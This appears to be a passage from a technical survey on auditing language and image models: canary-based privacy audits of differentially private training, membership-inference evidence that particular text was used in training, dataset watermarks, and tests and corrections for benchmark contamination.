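Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The test flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second, so the observed TPR is 30 percent and the observed FPR is 1 percent. With a negligible δ, the estimate of ε is ln(0.30/0.01), or 3.4. But the true rates may differ from the observed ones. *SnapAudit* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to use a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper one for the FPR. If the auditor allows a 2.5 percent chance of error for each, the limits are 27.2 percent and 1.83 percent, and the certified value is ln(0.272/0.0183), or about 2.7. Most of the drop from 3.4 comes from the FPR limit, because ten false positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

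An auditor who knows what kind of noise the training uses can infer more from the same counts. With bell-curve noise, telling the two groups of models apart is like telling a draw from a bell curve centred on 0 from a draw from one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance μ is then another measure of leakage, and the error rates give it directly:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, μ is −0.52 + 2.33, or about 1.8. For δ = 10⁻⁵ this corresponds to an ε of about 8.8, much more than 3.4. The reason is that the outcomes that determine ε at such a small δ are so rare that 2,000 runs would probably contain none of them, and the auditor has to extrapolate from common outcomes using the shape of the curve. If the leakage has some other shape, the figure of 8.8 is wrong, whereas the certified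 2.7 does not depend on the shape.

### From thousands of training runs to one

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) used data poisoning for this kind of audit in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*. They trained many models with and without a few poisoned examples and tested whether they could tell the two groups apart. Existing backdoor attacks worked badly because DP-SGD shortens the large gradients they rely on. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, a standard backdoor gave a lower bound on ε of at most 0.11, even when the researchers shortened the gradients but added no noise. No finite ε holds without noise.

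Their own attack pushes the weights in the direction where they vary least from run to run, which makes a small push easier to detect. Its lower bounds on ε were about ten times higher than those from earlier methods, and within about a factor of ten of the proven upper limits. An auditor who inserts k copies of the poisoned example has to divide the bound by k, because ε describes the effect of one example.

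The number of runs also limits how much leakage such an audit can show. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with 500 runs of each kind and 99 percent confidence, even a test that makes no errors can't show that ε is above 4.54. Training a large model once can cost millions of dollars, so training one a thousand times for an audit is impractical.

Nasr and colleagues cut the number of runs to two. Each of the many steps in a run adds fresh noise, so an auditor who can see every update to the weights gets many observations from one run. Using the bell-curve method on ordinary datasets, they found lower bounds close to the proven upper limits. The shop's auditor could not repeat this, because the shop shows them only the finished model's answers.

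*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* gets its many observations from many canaries instead. Canaries trained together influence the same weights, so the auditor's guesses about them are not independent and the usual confidence limits do not apply. The paper proves a bound that holds despite this dependence. If training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, the auditor is no more likely to get at least a given number of guesses right than to get at least that many heads from the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

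Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 80 right. The plain estimate of ε is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. To get a lower bound with 95 percent confidence, the auditor finds the ε at which the chance of 80 or more right guesses is 5 percent, which is about 0.96. The auditor can also skip uncertain canaries, guessing only on those with the highest and lowest scores. This raises the accuracy, but making fewer guesses widens the margin of error. Even 100 right guesses out of 100 give a lower bound of only about 3.5.

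### Interference between canaries

Suppose two of the shop's canaries mention the same invented brand of kettle, and only one goes into the training data. Training on that canary also makes the model better at predicting the other, an effect called interference, so the auditor may wrongly guess that both went in.

*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives an extreme example of leakage that a one-run audit misses. A program outputs only whether the number of inserted canaries is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the coin flips but one can work out the last one with certainty, so no finite ε holds. But the auditor in a one-run audit knows none of the flips, so for them the output contains no information about any single canary, and they will be right half the time, as if the program were perfectly private.

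One-run audits can also miss leaks that affect few people or happen in few runs. A program that publishes one randomly chosen customer's record has no finite ε, but its output doesn't help the auditor guess about anyone else. If a program has a 1 percent chance of publishing its whole dataset, an auditor who runs it once will probably see no leak. Keinan and colleagues prove that a one-run audit can get arbitrarily close to the true ε only if the number of canaries exposed at nearly that level grows without limit as the auditor adds more.

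Keinan and colleagues measured the gap in a simulation of DP-SGD with a true ε of 2. The auditor had much more access than the shop would give, and could watch every training step and insert gradients of their choice, each affecting only one of 1,000 coordinates. The average lower bound rose from 0.49 with one canary per coordinate to 0.62 with eight, because the auditor could choose the 100 clearest cases from a larger pool. Beyond a certain number of canaries, the added interference outweighed this benefit. Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the auditor the true coin flip after each guess, so that the auditor can subtract the effect of canaries they already know about. In a simplified one-step simulation, the bounds from this method kept improving as the researchers added canaries, while those from the ordinary method fell once there were more than five per coordinate.

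*Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the looseness to the calculation that converts guesses into a bound. If an auditor makes 10,000 guesses and reports only the 100 top-ranked ones, those should be unusually accurate even if the training is fairly private. Earlier methods did not account for this selection. The new method calculates how accurate the top-ranked guesses should be at each level of privacy and compares this with the accuracy the auditor achieved. It also removes a penalty in the original theorem that grows with δ times the number of canaries. In one test with δ = 0.01, the original method gave no meaningful bound for more than 100 canaries.

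When each canary has independent Gaussian noise, the bounds from the new calculation approach the true ε. This is consistent with the limits that Keinan and colleagues prove, because canaries with separate noise do not interfere with each other. When training mixes the canaries' effects, the guesses get worse. No calculation can produce a tight bound from poor guesses, as Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, so the obvious remedy is better canaries.

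### Designing canaries that do not interfere

In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how a small change to each pixel of their canary images would affect the auditor's success through the whole of training, then adjust the pixels to increase that success. Canaries made with a small network and ordinary training also worked on larger networks trained with DP-SGD, and in some settings they more than doubled the lower bound. However, the method doesn't explicitly discourage interference, and it requires retraining the network after every adjustment.

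*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that addresses both problems. It starts with the 10,000 training images whose removal would most change the network's performance on the removed image itself. From these it picks 1,000 canaries one at a time, choosing images that strongly affect their own scores and only weakly affect the scores of those already picked. It then adjusts the canaries' pixels to make them easier to detect, with a penalty whenever the network represents two of them in similar ways. The penalty comes from an exact result for linear regression, where one canary has no effect on another's loss if the two are at right angles in a suitable sense. The method also updates a single network as it goes instead of starting over with a new one.

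For networks trained on CIFAR-10 without added noise, strengthening the penalty cut measured interference about tenfold, and the true positive rate at a 5 percent false positive rate rose from 11 to 31 percent. At the same false positive rate, ordinary images used as canaries gave a true positive rate of 5 percent, no better than guessing. The rate was 15 percent for the canaries from Boglioni and colleagues and 22 percent for images with wrong labels. The Boglioni canaries took 96 to 120 hours to make, compared with 1.2 hours for the new ones.

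Repeated training is still more sensitive than a one-run audit. With one carefully designed canary and 1,288 training runs, Dagréou and colleagues reached a TPR of 72 percent, but this took about 170 GPU-hours, compared with 1.3 for the whole one-run audit. The two rates measure slightly different things, because the 72 percent is for a single canary over many runs, while the one-run audit's rate is for many canaries in a single run.

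### Canaries for language models

Effective canaries are also hard to write for text. If a canary reads like every other email, the model could predict it well without having seen it, so training on it changes the model's predictions little. A string of random characters is harder to predict, but the model may be unable to memorize it. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, and these may not have the capacity to memorize such a string.

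For *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, published in June 2026, researchers at Google had a language model write the canaries at a high temperature setting, which makes the model pick unlikely words more often. They asked for realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, the model writes a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2, the email starts normally and then becomes incoherent, and at 3 it is mostly a jumble of words and scripts. The auditor only needs to know the general format of the private data to write the prompt, and can read the canaries or insert them repeatedly without exposing a real person.

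The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, using LoRA. For each type of canary they wrote 6,000 and randomly chose 3,000 to insert, keeping the rest for comparison. In the main experiments each inserted canary appeared ten times, and together they replaced 6.4 percent of the training data. The score of a canary c was

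s(c) = log P(c | fine-tuned model) − log P(c | original model).

Subtracting the second term corrects for text that is easy to predict anyway. An auditor can compute this score without seeing the weights if both models return probabilities.

They compared the new canaries with several older types:

- real Enron emails kept out of training
- random tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word)
- the beginnings of real emails with endings written by a model
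- a pair of rare tokens repeated over and over
- a template filled with invented personal details

High-temperature canaries were the easiest to recognize, whether the researchers inserted them once or 30 times. Canaries made of random tokens were hard to recognize when repeated fewer than 30 times, so more randomness does not always make a better canary.

The best temperature depends on what the auditor wants to test. In a second attack, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked whether it could produce the next ten. Canaries written at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 worked best for this attack, and beat all the older types, because a model is more likely to reproduce text it might have written itself. The best temperature also depends on the number of trainable weights. In a smaller model with 1 billion weights, the best temperature for recognition was between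 0.8 and 1 with the smallest LoRA setting and 2 with the largest. An auditor who uses one type of canary could therefore miss leakage that another type would reveal.

These figures are for text that appears ten times in the training data, so a customer who wrote to the shop once would probably be less exposed. The researchers used so many canaries to get clear statistics. They suggest that a developer auditing a real product might use fewer, since canaries can make the final model slightly worse.

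### Leakage through synthetic data

A company might keep its fine-tuned model private and release only text it generates, believing that this protects the people in the training data. The same researchers tested this by having each fine-tuned model generate 100,000 emails. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those emails and used it to score the canaries. This second model was never trained on the canaries, so if it gives higher probabilities to the ones in the first model's training data, the information must have passed through the released emails.

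An earlier audit searched the synthetic text for the canaries' word pairs and found almost nothing. The new audit found much more, as the results for canaries inserted ten times show.

| Canary type | TPR at 1% FPR, word pairs | TPR at 1% FPR, second model | TPR at 10% FPR, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 64.5% |
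| Temperature 3 | 1.5% | 24.3% | 52.9% |
| Real email with model-written ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Held-out Enron email | 1.4% | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | 17.1% |

A company relying on the word-pair audit would have thought the emails were close to safe. The researchers suggest that a canary slightly shifts the model's choice of words and topics across many emails, and that training a second model adds up these shifts. Releasing only the emails still protected the canaries significantly better than giving access to the fine-tuned model. Leakage also depended heavily on repetition. When each canary appeared in the training data three times instead of ten, no type had a TPR above 3 percent at an FPR of 1 percent.

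### Language models trained with differential privacy

Unlike the models in those experiments, *VaultGemma* (2025) has a formal privacy guarantee. Google trained this language model, which has 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. Its developers described it at release as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy. For models of this size or larger, an audit that needs only one training run is the realistic option.

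The Google researchers also tried their canaries on a 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 that they fine-tuned with DP-SGD, inserting each canary once. They deliberately added very little noise, with a standard deviation of 1/256 of the maximum gradient length. The proven upper limit on μ was about 13,000, or 572 under a more realistic assumption about how often training uses each example. Both limits are too large to offer practical protection. When the model had become as accurate as one trained without noise, the temperature-sampled canaries gave a μ above 1.35, but none of the older types did. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to a TPR of 75 percent at an FPR of 25 percent.

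*SnapAudit* tests a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, but with the private examples in the prompt, not in the training data. Changing the model made almost no difference, because the privacy mechanism around it determined how much leaked. We therefore can't infer from this result how well an auditor could test a model of that size that had been trained with noise.

### What high and low results mean

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an audit gives a lower limit. If a developer claims that ε is at most 2 and an audit finds that it is at least 2.7 at the same δ, the claim is false, barring the small chance that the audit is wrong. The auditor can show this without knowing whether the proof contains a mistake or the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. For example, a programmer might shorten the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient, which could let one unusual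 conversation influence the model far more than the proof allows.

Such mistakes have included poorly handled random seeds, rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and a refinement of DP-SGD whose impressive results rested on an incorrect analysis (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025, *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*). Nasr and colleagues used their audit to find bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed.

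A low result is much harder to interpret. The training may be private, or the auditor may have used weak canaries, a poor test or too few guesses. Jagielski and colleagues think it is hopeless to try to anticipate all future attacks. They compare audits to attempts to break a cipher, which can expose a weak cipher and give some confidence in one that survives. Repeating the same attack doesn't help if a better one exists, as the word-pair audit of synthetic emails illustrates.

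Current one-run audits can miss large errors. Dagréou and colleagues tested their canaries on image networks trained with DP-SGD, using only the finished networks' outputs. The audits' lower bound on ε averaged 0.98 when the proven limit was 10, and 0.21 when the limit was 4. So if a developer claimed an ε of 1 but a bug had weakened the protection to that of the networks with a limit of 10, the audit would miss the error about half the time.

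## Can an auditor prove that particular text was used in training?

Bounds on privacy leakage describe a training program in general, but people outside the company often want to know whether particular text was used. The shop's auditor has never seen the text used to train the general-purpose model that the shop fine-tuned. Suppose a publisher of consumer-advice articles suspects that the model's developer trained it on the publisher's articles, and the developer won't comment. The publisher wants evidence that would convince a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, call such evidence a training data proof and argue that ordinary membership inference can't supply it.

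The usual approach is to compute the model's loss on an article and treat a low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it. But some articles are easy to predict even if the model never saw them, so a judge would want to know how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer used an article. Measuring this false positive rate directly requires training the same model many times on the same data without the article. Nobody outside the company knows the data, and even one more training run of a large model costs too much.

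### Comparison texts that could not have been in the training data

Researchers have therefore estimated the false positive rate from other texts the model can't have seen, such as articles published after the developer collected its data. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this estimate can be wrong. Suppose half of all models trained without the article would predict it well by luck, and no model predicts the newer articles well. An auditor using the newer articles would estimate a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate is 50 percent.

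Newer articles also differ from older ones in ways that have nothing to do with training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight published collections for testing membership inference, using classifiers that read only the texts or captions and never query a model. These classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight. In one collection, WikiMIA, the possible training texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the comparison texts are pages about events after 2022. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the best attack with access to a model identified 43.2 percent of the older pages. A classifier based only on the words in each page identified 94.7 percent, and checking the dates mentioned in the text identified 52.3 percent. An attack that does well on such a collection may therefore be detecting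 the age of a text rather than whether the model was trained on it.

Narrowing the gap in dates reduces the problem but does not remove it. One collection compares scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a computer vision conference whose submission deadline fell that month. At a 1 percent false positive rate, their word-based classifier identified 2.7 percent of the February papers, while the best attack identified 2.5 percent. A narrow window also limits the claim to articles published just before the cutoff, and the developer may have copied the publisher's website a year earlier, before those articles appeared.

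Authors could instead compare the published text with their own unpublished drafts. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model might assign it a higher probability without having been trained on either. Even if the versions were equally good, publishing one changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and none of the novels would still assign a much higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

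### Publishing one of many equally likely versions

Comparison texts are valid if each had the same chance of being the published one and the choice affected nothing else in the training data. The publisher can arrange this by preparing N versions of a text that differ only in a random string, publishing one chosen uniformly at random, and keeping the others private. Later, the auditor ranks all N versions by the model's loss on each.

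If the model is independent of the choice, the published version is equally likely to land anywhere in the list. The probability that it lands among the top k is therefore at most

k/N.

If the published version ranks third out of 1,000, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true) is 0.003. This holds for any model and any training data, so the test requires no retraining. A version may score well even if the model wasn't trained on it, but that causes a false alarm only if the publisher happened to choose that version. If there are too many versions to score, as with a nine-digit code, the auditor can rank the published one against a random sample of the rest.

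*Excess Separability* (2026), which studies how to detect test questions in training data, also concludes that random assignment before training is the only way to make comparison sets exactly comparable. The random string should also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code, where only automated crawlers are likely to read it. A positive result proves that the string reached the training data, but the string might have come from a copy of the page on another site. A negative result may only mean that the developer removed hidden code before training.

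The string must also have a detectable effect on the model, and one appearance may not be enough. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) have the publisher put the same random sequence in many documents. They found that the signal weakens as the training set grows, but stays strong if the model grows too. They also tested BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, on SHA hashes, which are random-looking strings of characters, that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times.

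Ranking the versions requires the model's probabilities for text that the auditor chooses, which many chat services don't provide. A publisher that prepared nothing in advance can still try to make the model reproduce a long passage, which requires only the text of the model's answers. If a prompt has a huge number of plausible continuations, a model that never saw the passage is very unlikely to produce it word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but for several sentences of unusual prose the rate is close to zero. However, a model can learn from an article without being able to reproduce it.

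### The order of a benchmark's questions

Some existing datasets happen to contain a random choice that an auditor can use. If the makers of a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, shuffled it before publication, its order is one of many that were equally likely. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use this to test whether a model trained on the benchmark. They join the questions into one long text and compare the model's probability for the published order with its probability for m random reorderings. If b of the reorderings are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

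(b + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 reorderings, all less probable than the published order, the p-value is 0.01. Smaller p-values require more reorderings, so the researchers also developed a version that needs less computation. It splits the benchmark into, for example, 50 groups of consecutive questions and compares the published order within each group with the average of several reorderings. A t-test then checks whether the published order is more probable on average across the groups. Both versions need probabilities from the model, but neither needs a reference model.

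Oren and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens that included ten benchmarks, each appearing between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared ten or more times and none of the three that appeared once. Further experiments put the detection limit at about four copies. They then applied the test to four public models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline given how many tests they had run.

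If the published order was not random, the test can give false alarms. A model may assign a higher probability to an order that groups similar questions, whether or not it was trained on them. Oren and colleagues had to exclude 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the test flagged models that could not have trained on them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of them. Those results are proof only if the benchmarks' makers had shuffled the questions.

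A negative result also needs care, because it is hard to know beforehand how many questions are enough. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) predicted the number needed for 80 percent power in a permutation test, which uses reshuffling in the same way. The power fell short in all three direct checks, and in two of them it was still clearly too low with 40 percent more questions.

### Watermarks that show up in ordinary answers

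A developer can defeat the order test by shuffling the questions before training. A watermark in the wording survives shuffling, and an auditor may be able to detect it using only the text the model writes.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, randomly choose 250 pairs of fairly common words as a secret key. A language model then edits the dataset so that the words in each pair occur together more often. For example, it worked "found" and "scientists" into a question about why the Moon orbits the Earth. To test a suspect model, the auditor asks it for 20,000 new questions and checks which word pairs occur together unusually often. If 2 percent of all the pairs that could have been in the key do so, about five of the 250 secret pairs should be among them by chance. If 15 are, the p-value is about 0.0002. The calculation is exact for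 any model whose training did not depend on the key, because the only randomness it uses is the owner's choice of pairs.

At a 5 percent significance level, the test succeeded in 58 of 60 trials on four models fine-tuned on watermarked benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues added other text until one of these benchmarks made up 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning data, all four models still gave significant results. At 0.7 percent, only the two larger ones did. These experiments cover fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the watermark would survive among the trillions of tokens used for earlier training.

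*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which uses a language model to rewrite the whole dataset while a secret key nudges the model's choice of words. Models fine-tuned on the rewritten text pick up a slight preference for the same choices. For one model fine-tuned on rewritten medical questions, the reported p-value was about 10⁻¹⁷². On another dataset, the signal remained strong after further training on 2.9 million ordinary examples.

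Such tiny p-values depend on assumptions about how the scores behave in models that never saw the dataset. None of the 12 checks on such models gave a false alarm, but six of the p-values were 0.98 or higher. If the assumptions held, only about one in 50 would be that high. The detections may well be real, but the exact p-values are not reliable.

Wrong assumptions can also cause false accusations. In an earlier method called STAMP, the owner publishes one rewritten version of a benchmark, keeps several others private, and tests whether the suspect model predicts the public one better. The test counts each question as separate evidence. But all the public questions were rewritten with the same key, so a model that is better at predicting that key's wording will predict many of them better at once. Huang and colleagues found a false positive rate as high as 15.8 percent when it should have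 been 5 percent according to STAMP's formula. If the owner instead ranked the one public version against eight private ones, the lowest possible p-value would be one in nine.

### An experiment with 7,814 coin flips

These methods look for a random string, an order or a watermark. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much evidence ordinary documents leave. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with 1 billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also released the training data and the order in which it was used. The model had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a further stage. The researchers repeated this further stage with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2 percent of the chunks with their own documents.

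They had prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally easy for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The institute's own run, which used the same random seed, showed what the model would have been like without the inserted documents.

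Each document d gets the score

τ(d) = L_new(d) − L_original(d),

where L is the average log-probability that a model gives to the document's tokens. The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. The researchers had searched the earlier training data to check that it contained neither document.

The inserted document scored higher than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs, which is far too consistent to be chance. The average difference was 0.0221, which means that one appearance raised the probability of each token by about 2 percent. But the test is of little use for judging a single document. Its AUC was 0.767, and at a 1 percent false positive rate it detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of the documents flagged at that rate would be false positives.

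### Why a dozen documents are enough when one is not

Scores also vary for reasons other than whether the document itself was in training. The documents left out gained 0.0243 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0286, probably because the model had trained on related ones. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and the arXiv papers left out gained 0.0421, more than the extra 0.0232 an arXiv paper gained from being inserted. A high score may therefore mean that the model trained on the paper, or only that it trained on similar ones.

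Comparing a document with its partner removes most of what the two have in common. The differences within pairs still have a standard deviation of 0.0309, which is larger than their average of 0.0221. But these variations are partly independent, so they tend to cancel out over several pairs, while the effect of training remains. Averaging 13 pairs cuts the standard deviation to 0.0309/√13, or about 0.0086, which puts the expected average 2.6 standard deviations above zero. A test with a 5 percent false positive rate then detects the training 80 percent of the time.

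Using more documents does not correct the error from a poorly chosen comparison set. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the model's training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 percent of the time. So the publisher can't compare any 13 of its articles with whatever other text is available. It could pair up similar articles in advance and flip a coin to decide which of each pair to put online. Even then, other websites might quote the published ones, which could not happen in this experiment.

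Knowing the type of document also helps in testing individual documents. Setting a separate threshold for each source raised the share of training documents caught at a 1 percent false positive rate from 3.8 to 16.5 percent. Also adjusting the score for how noisy each document's token probabilities are raised it to 31.4 percent. Most of the gain came from short texts. With separate thresholds and the original score, the test caught 52 percent of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5 percent of the full-length arXiv papers.

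### More realistic reference models

An auditor of a real model would not have an otherwise identical model trained without the suspect documents, so the researchers repeated the analysis with reference models that an outsider might have.

| Reference model | AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Pairs for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| Same data in a different random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
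| Published model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |

The reference model trained in a different order works almost as well as the exact counterfactual, but it was trained on the official data. An outsider would have to reconstruct that data before paying for the training. Access to the rest of the training data therefore helps a great deal in testing for a suspected addition. Without a reference model, the best method had an AUC of 0.566 and caught 1.6 percent of the inserted documents. Every method in the study also requires the probability of each token, so an auditor with only a chat account could use none of them.

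### Repetition and later training

The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of times a document appeared. At a 1 percent false positive rate, testing with the exact counterfactual caught 6 percent of arXiv papers that appeared once, 14 percent of those that appeared twice, 41 percent of those that appeared four times and 79 percent of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough, because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Still, an article that many websites have copied is much easier to trace than one that appeared in a single place.

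The documents' effects on the model also faded as training continued. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end, while those inserted late kept 82 percent. But training changes the weights less as this stage goes on, so the late documents had a lower peak. These two differences almost cancelled out, so the final model showed similar traces of early and late documents. With a different training schedule, early documents might be harder to detect.

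Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full procedure for this, including reinforcement learning, to both their model and the original, and 89 percent of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because scores became more variable and the effect shifted between documents. A developer therefore can't count on this later training to erase evidence that it used a collection. The study covers one small model and one stage of its training, and the researchers added the tests on collections and later training after fixing their original plan. Both results therefore need repeating on larger models.

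## Can known insertions correct a test score or confirm a deletion?

Suppose the shop chose its general-purpose model for a high benchmark score, and the auditor learns that some of the benchmark's questions were in the training data. To decide how much of the score to discount, the auditor needs to know how strongly such a model retains a question that appeared once or 16 times. Researchers can measure this by inserting texts into training data a known number of times.

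### The Hubble models

For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models in pairs. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary English web text, and the perturbed model trained on the same text with added book passages, biographies, chats and benchmark questions. The researchers inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The main set has eight models, with a pair for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion weights) and amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched an item, so that the copy counts would be right.

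The small and large corpora received the same additions. For a given number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than the one trained on 100 billion. An auditor can therefore infer little about memorization from a copy count without knowing the size of the corpus. The size of the model also matters, because the larger models memorized texts from fewer copies.

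Six more models, each with 1 billion weights, received the insertions during only part of their training. The finished model had not memorized them when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it memorized more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. The OLMo 2 study found similar traces from documents inserted early and late, but all its insertions fell within a short final stage of training.

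How much memorization an auditor finds also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the small corpus, the loss showed an effect at four copies, but word-for-word reproduction showed none until 16.

Adding benchmark questions to the training data mostly helped the models with those questions and not with others from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a word in a sentence refers to, accuracy fell when the test used a different format from the inserted copy. This suggests correcting a score question by question instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

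### Spiking the training data

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct a test score for contamination. Before training, the developer inserts some benchmark questions at known rates and keeps others out. After training, the developer computes a membership score for each of these questions. One such score is based on the words to which the model assigned the lowest probability, adjusted for how predictable each position was. The developer then fits a curve that converts the score into a probability that the question was in the training data, and applies the curve to the rest of the benchmark.

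Let yᵢ be 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let mᵢ be the estimated probability that the question was in the training data. The weighting estimator counts each answer less the more likely it is that the model memorized it:

Σ(1 − mᵢ)yᵢ / Σ(1 − mᵢ).

The combined estimator also needs cᵢ, the probability that the model would have answered correctly without contamination. The researchers estimate this from how confident a different language model is in the right answer. With n questions, the corrected score is

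(1/n) Σ [mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ].

It mostly uses the real answer when a question looks clean, and mostly the estimate when it looks memorized.

Suppose a model gets eight of ten questions right. Three look memorized, with mᵢ = 0.9, and the model gets all three right. The other seven have mᵢ = 0.1, and it gets five of them right. The weighting estimator gives (3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9)/(3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.9) = 4.8/6.6, or 73 percent.

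Now suppose the three suspicious questions are hard, with cᵢ = 0.3, while the others have cᵢ = 0.7. Each suspicious question then contributes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37 to the combined estimate. The five other right answers contribute 0.97 each and the two wrong ones 0.07 each. The total is 6.1 out of ten, or 61 percent. If the model would have solved one of the three hard questions without training on them, its clean score is 60 percent. The weighting estimate is too high because it gives the hard questions very little weight, so it mostly reflects performance on the easier ones. If the three questions had been no harder than the others, with cᵢ = 0.7, the combined estimate would have been 72 percent, close to the weighting estimate.

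### How well the correction works

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on the pair of Hubble models with 8 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. They repeatedly drew 500 questions, 30 percent of them contaminated, from each of several benchmarks and tried to recover the standard model's score. These are the typical errors (root mean square, in percentage points) for MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

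| Contaminated questions | No correction | Weighting | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

A single copy is hard to detect, but it inflates the score very little. With more copies, the combined estimator removes most of the error if the contaminated questions are a random selection. If they are the hard ones, the combined estimator leaves an error of 15 points, because estimates of how the model would have answered without contamination are least accurate for hard questions. Replacing every answer with such an estimate reduces the error to 10.5 points in that case. If the contaminated questions are easy, the model would have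 got them right anyway, and correcting the score makes it less accurate. An auditor therefore needs some idea of which questions leaked before choosing an estimator.

Calibrating the memorization detector takes only about ten spiked examples, because the curve has two parameters, but estimating cᵢ takes several hundred. The spiked texts don't have to come from the benchmark. For heavily contaminated MMLU questions, a detector calibrated on Wikipedia passages cut the weighting estimator's error from 13.1 to 5.5 points, and one calibrated on MMLU cut it to 4.7. But at 16 copies, the Wikipedia version had an error of 6.9 points, slightly worse than no correction.

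The estimated probabilities also depend on how common contamination is in the calibration set. If the developer spiked half of those questions and only one in 20 of a new benchmark's questions leaked, the detector will overestimate mᵢ.

These experiments cover only exact copies, but real leaks often include paraphrases. The detector needs the model's word probabilities, and only the developer can spike the training data. However, Wei and colleagues suggest that developers could release the list of spiked examples to outside auditors, who could do the calibration themselves.

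### Many experiments in one training run

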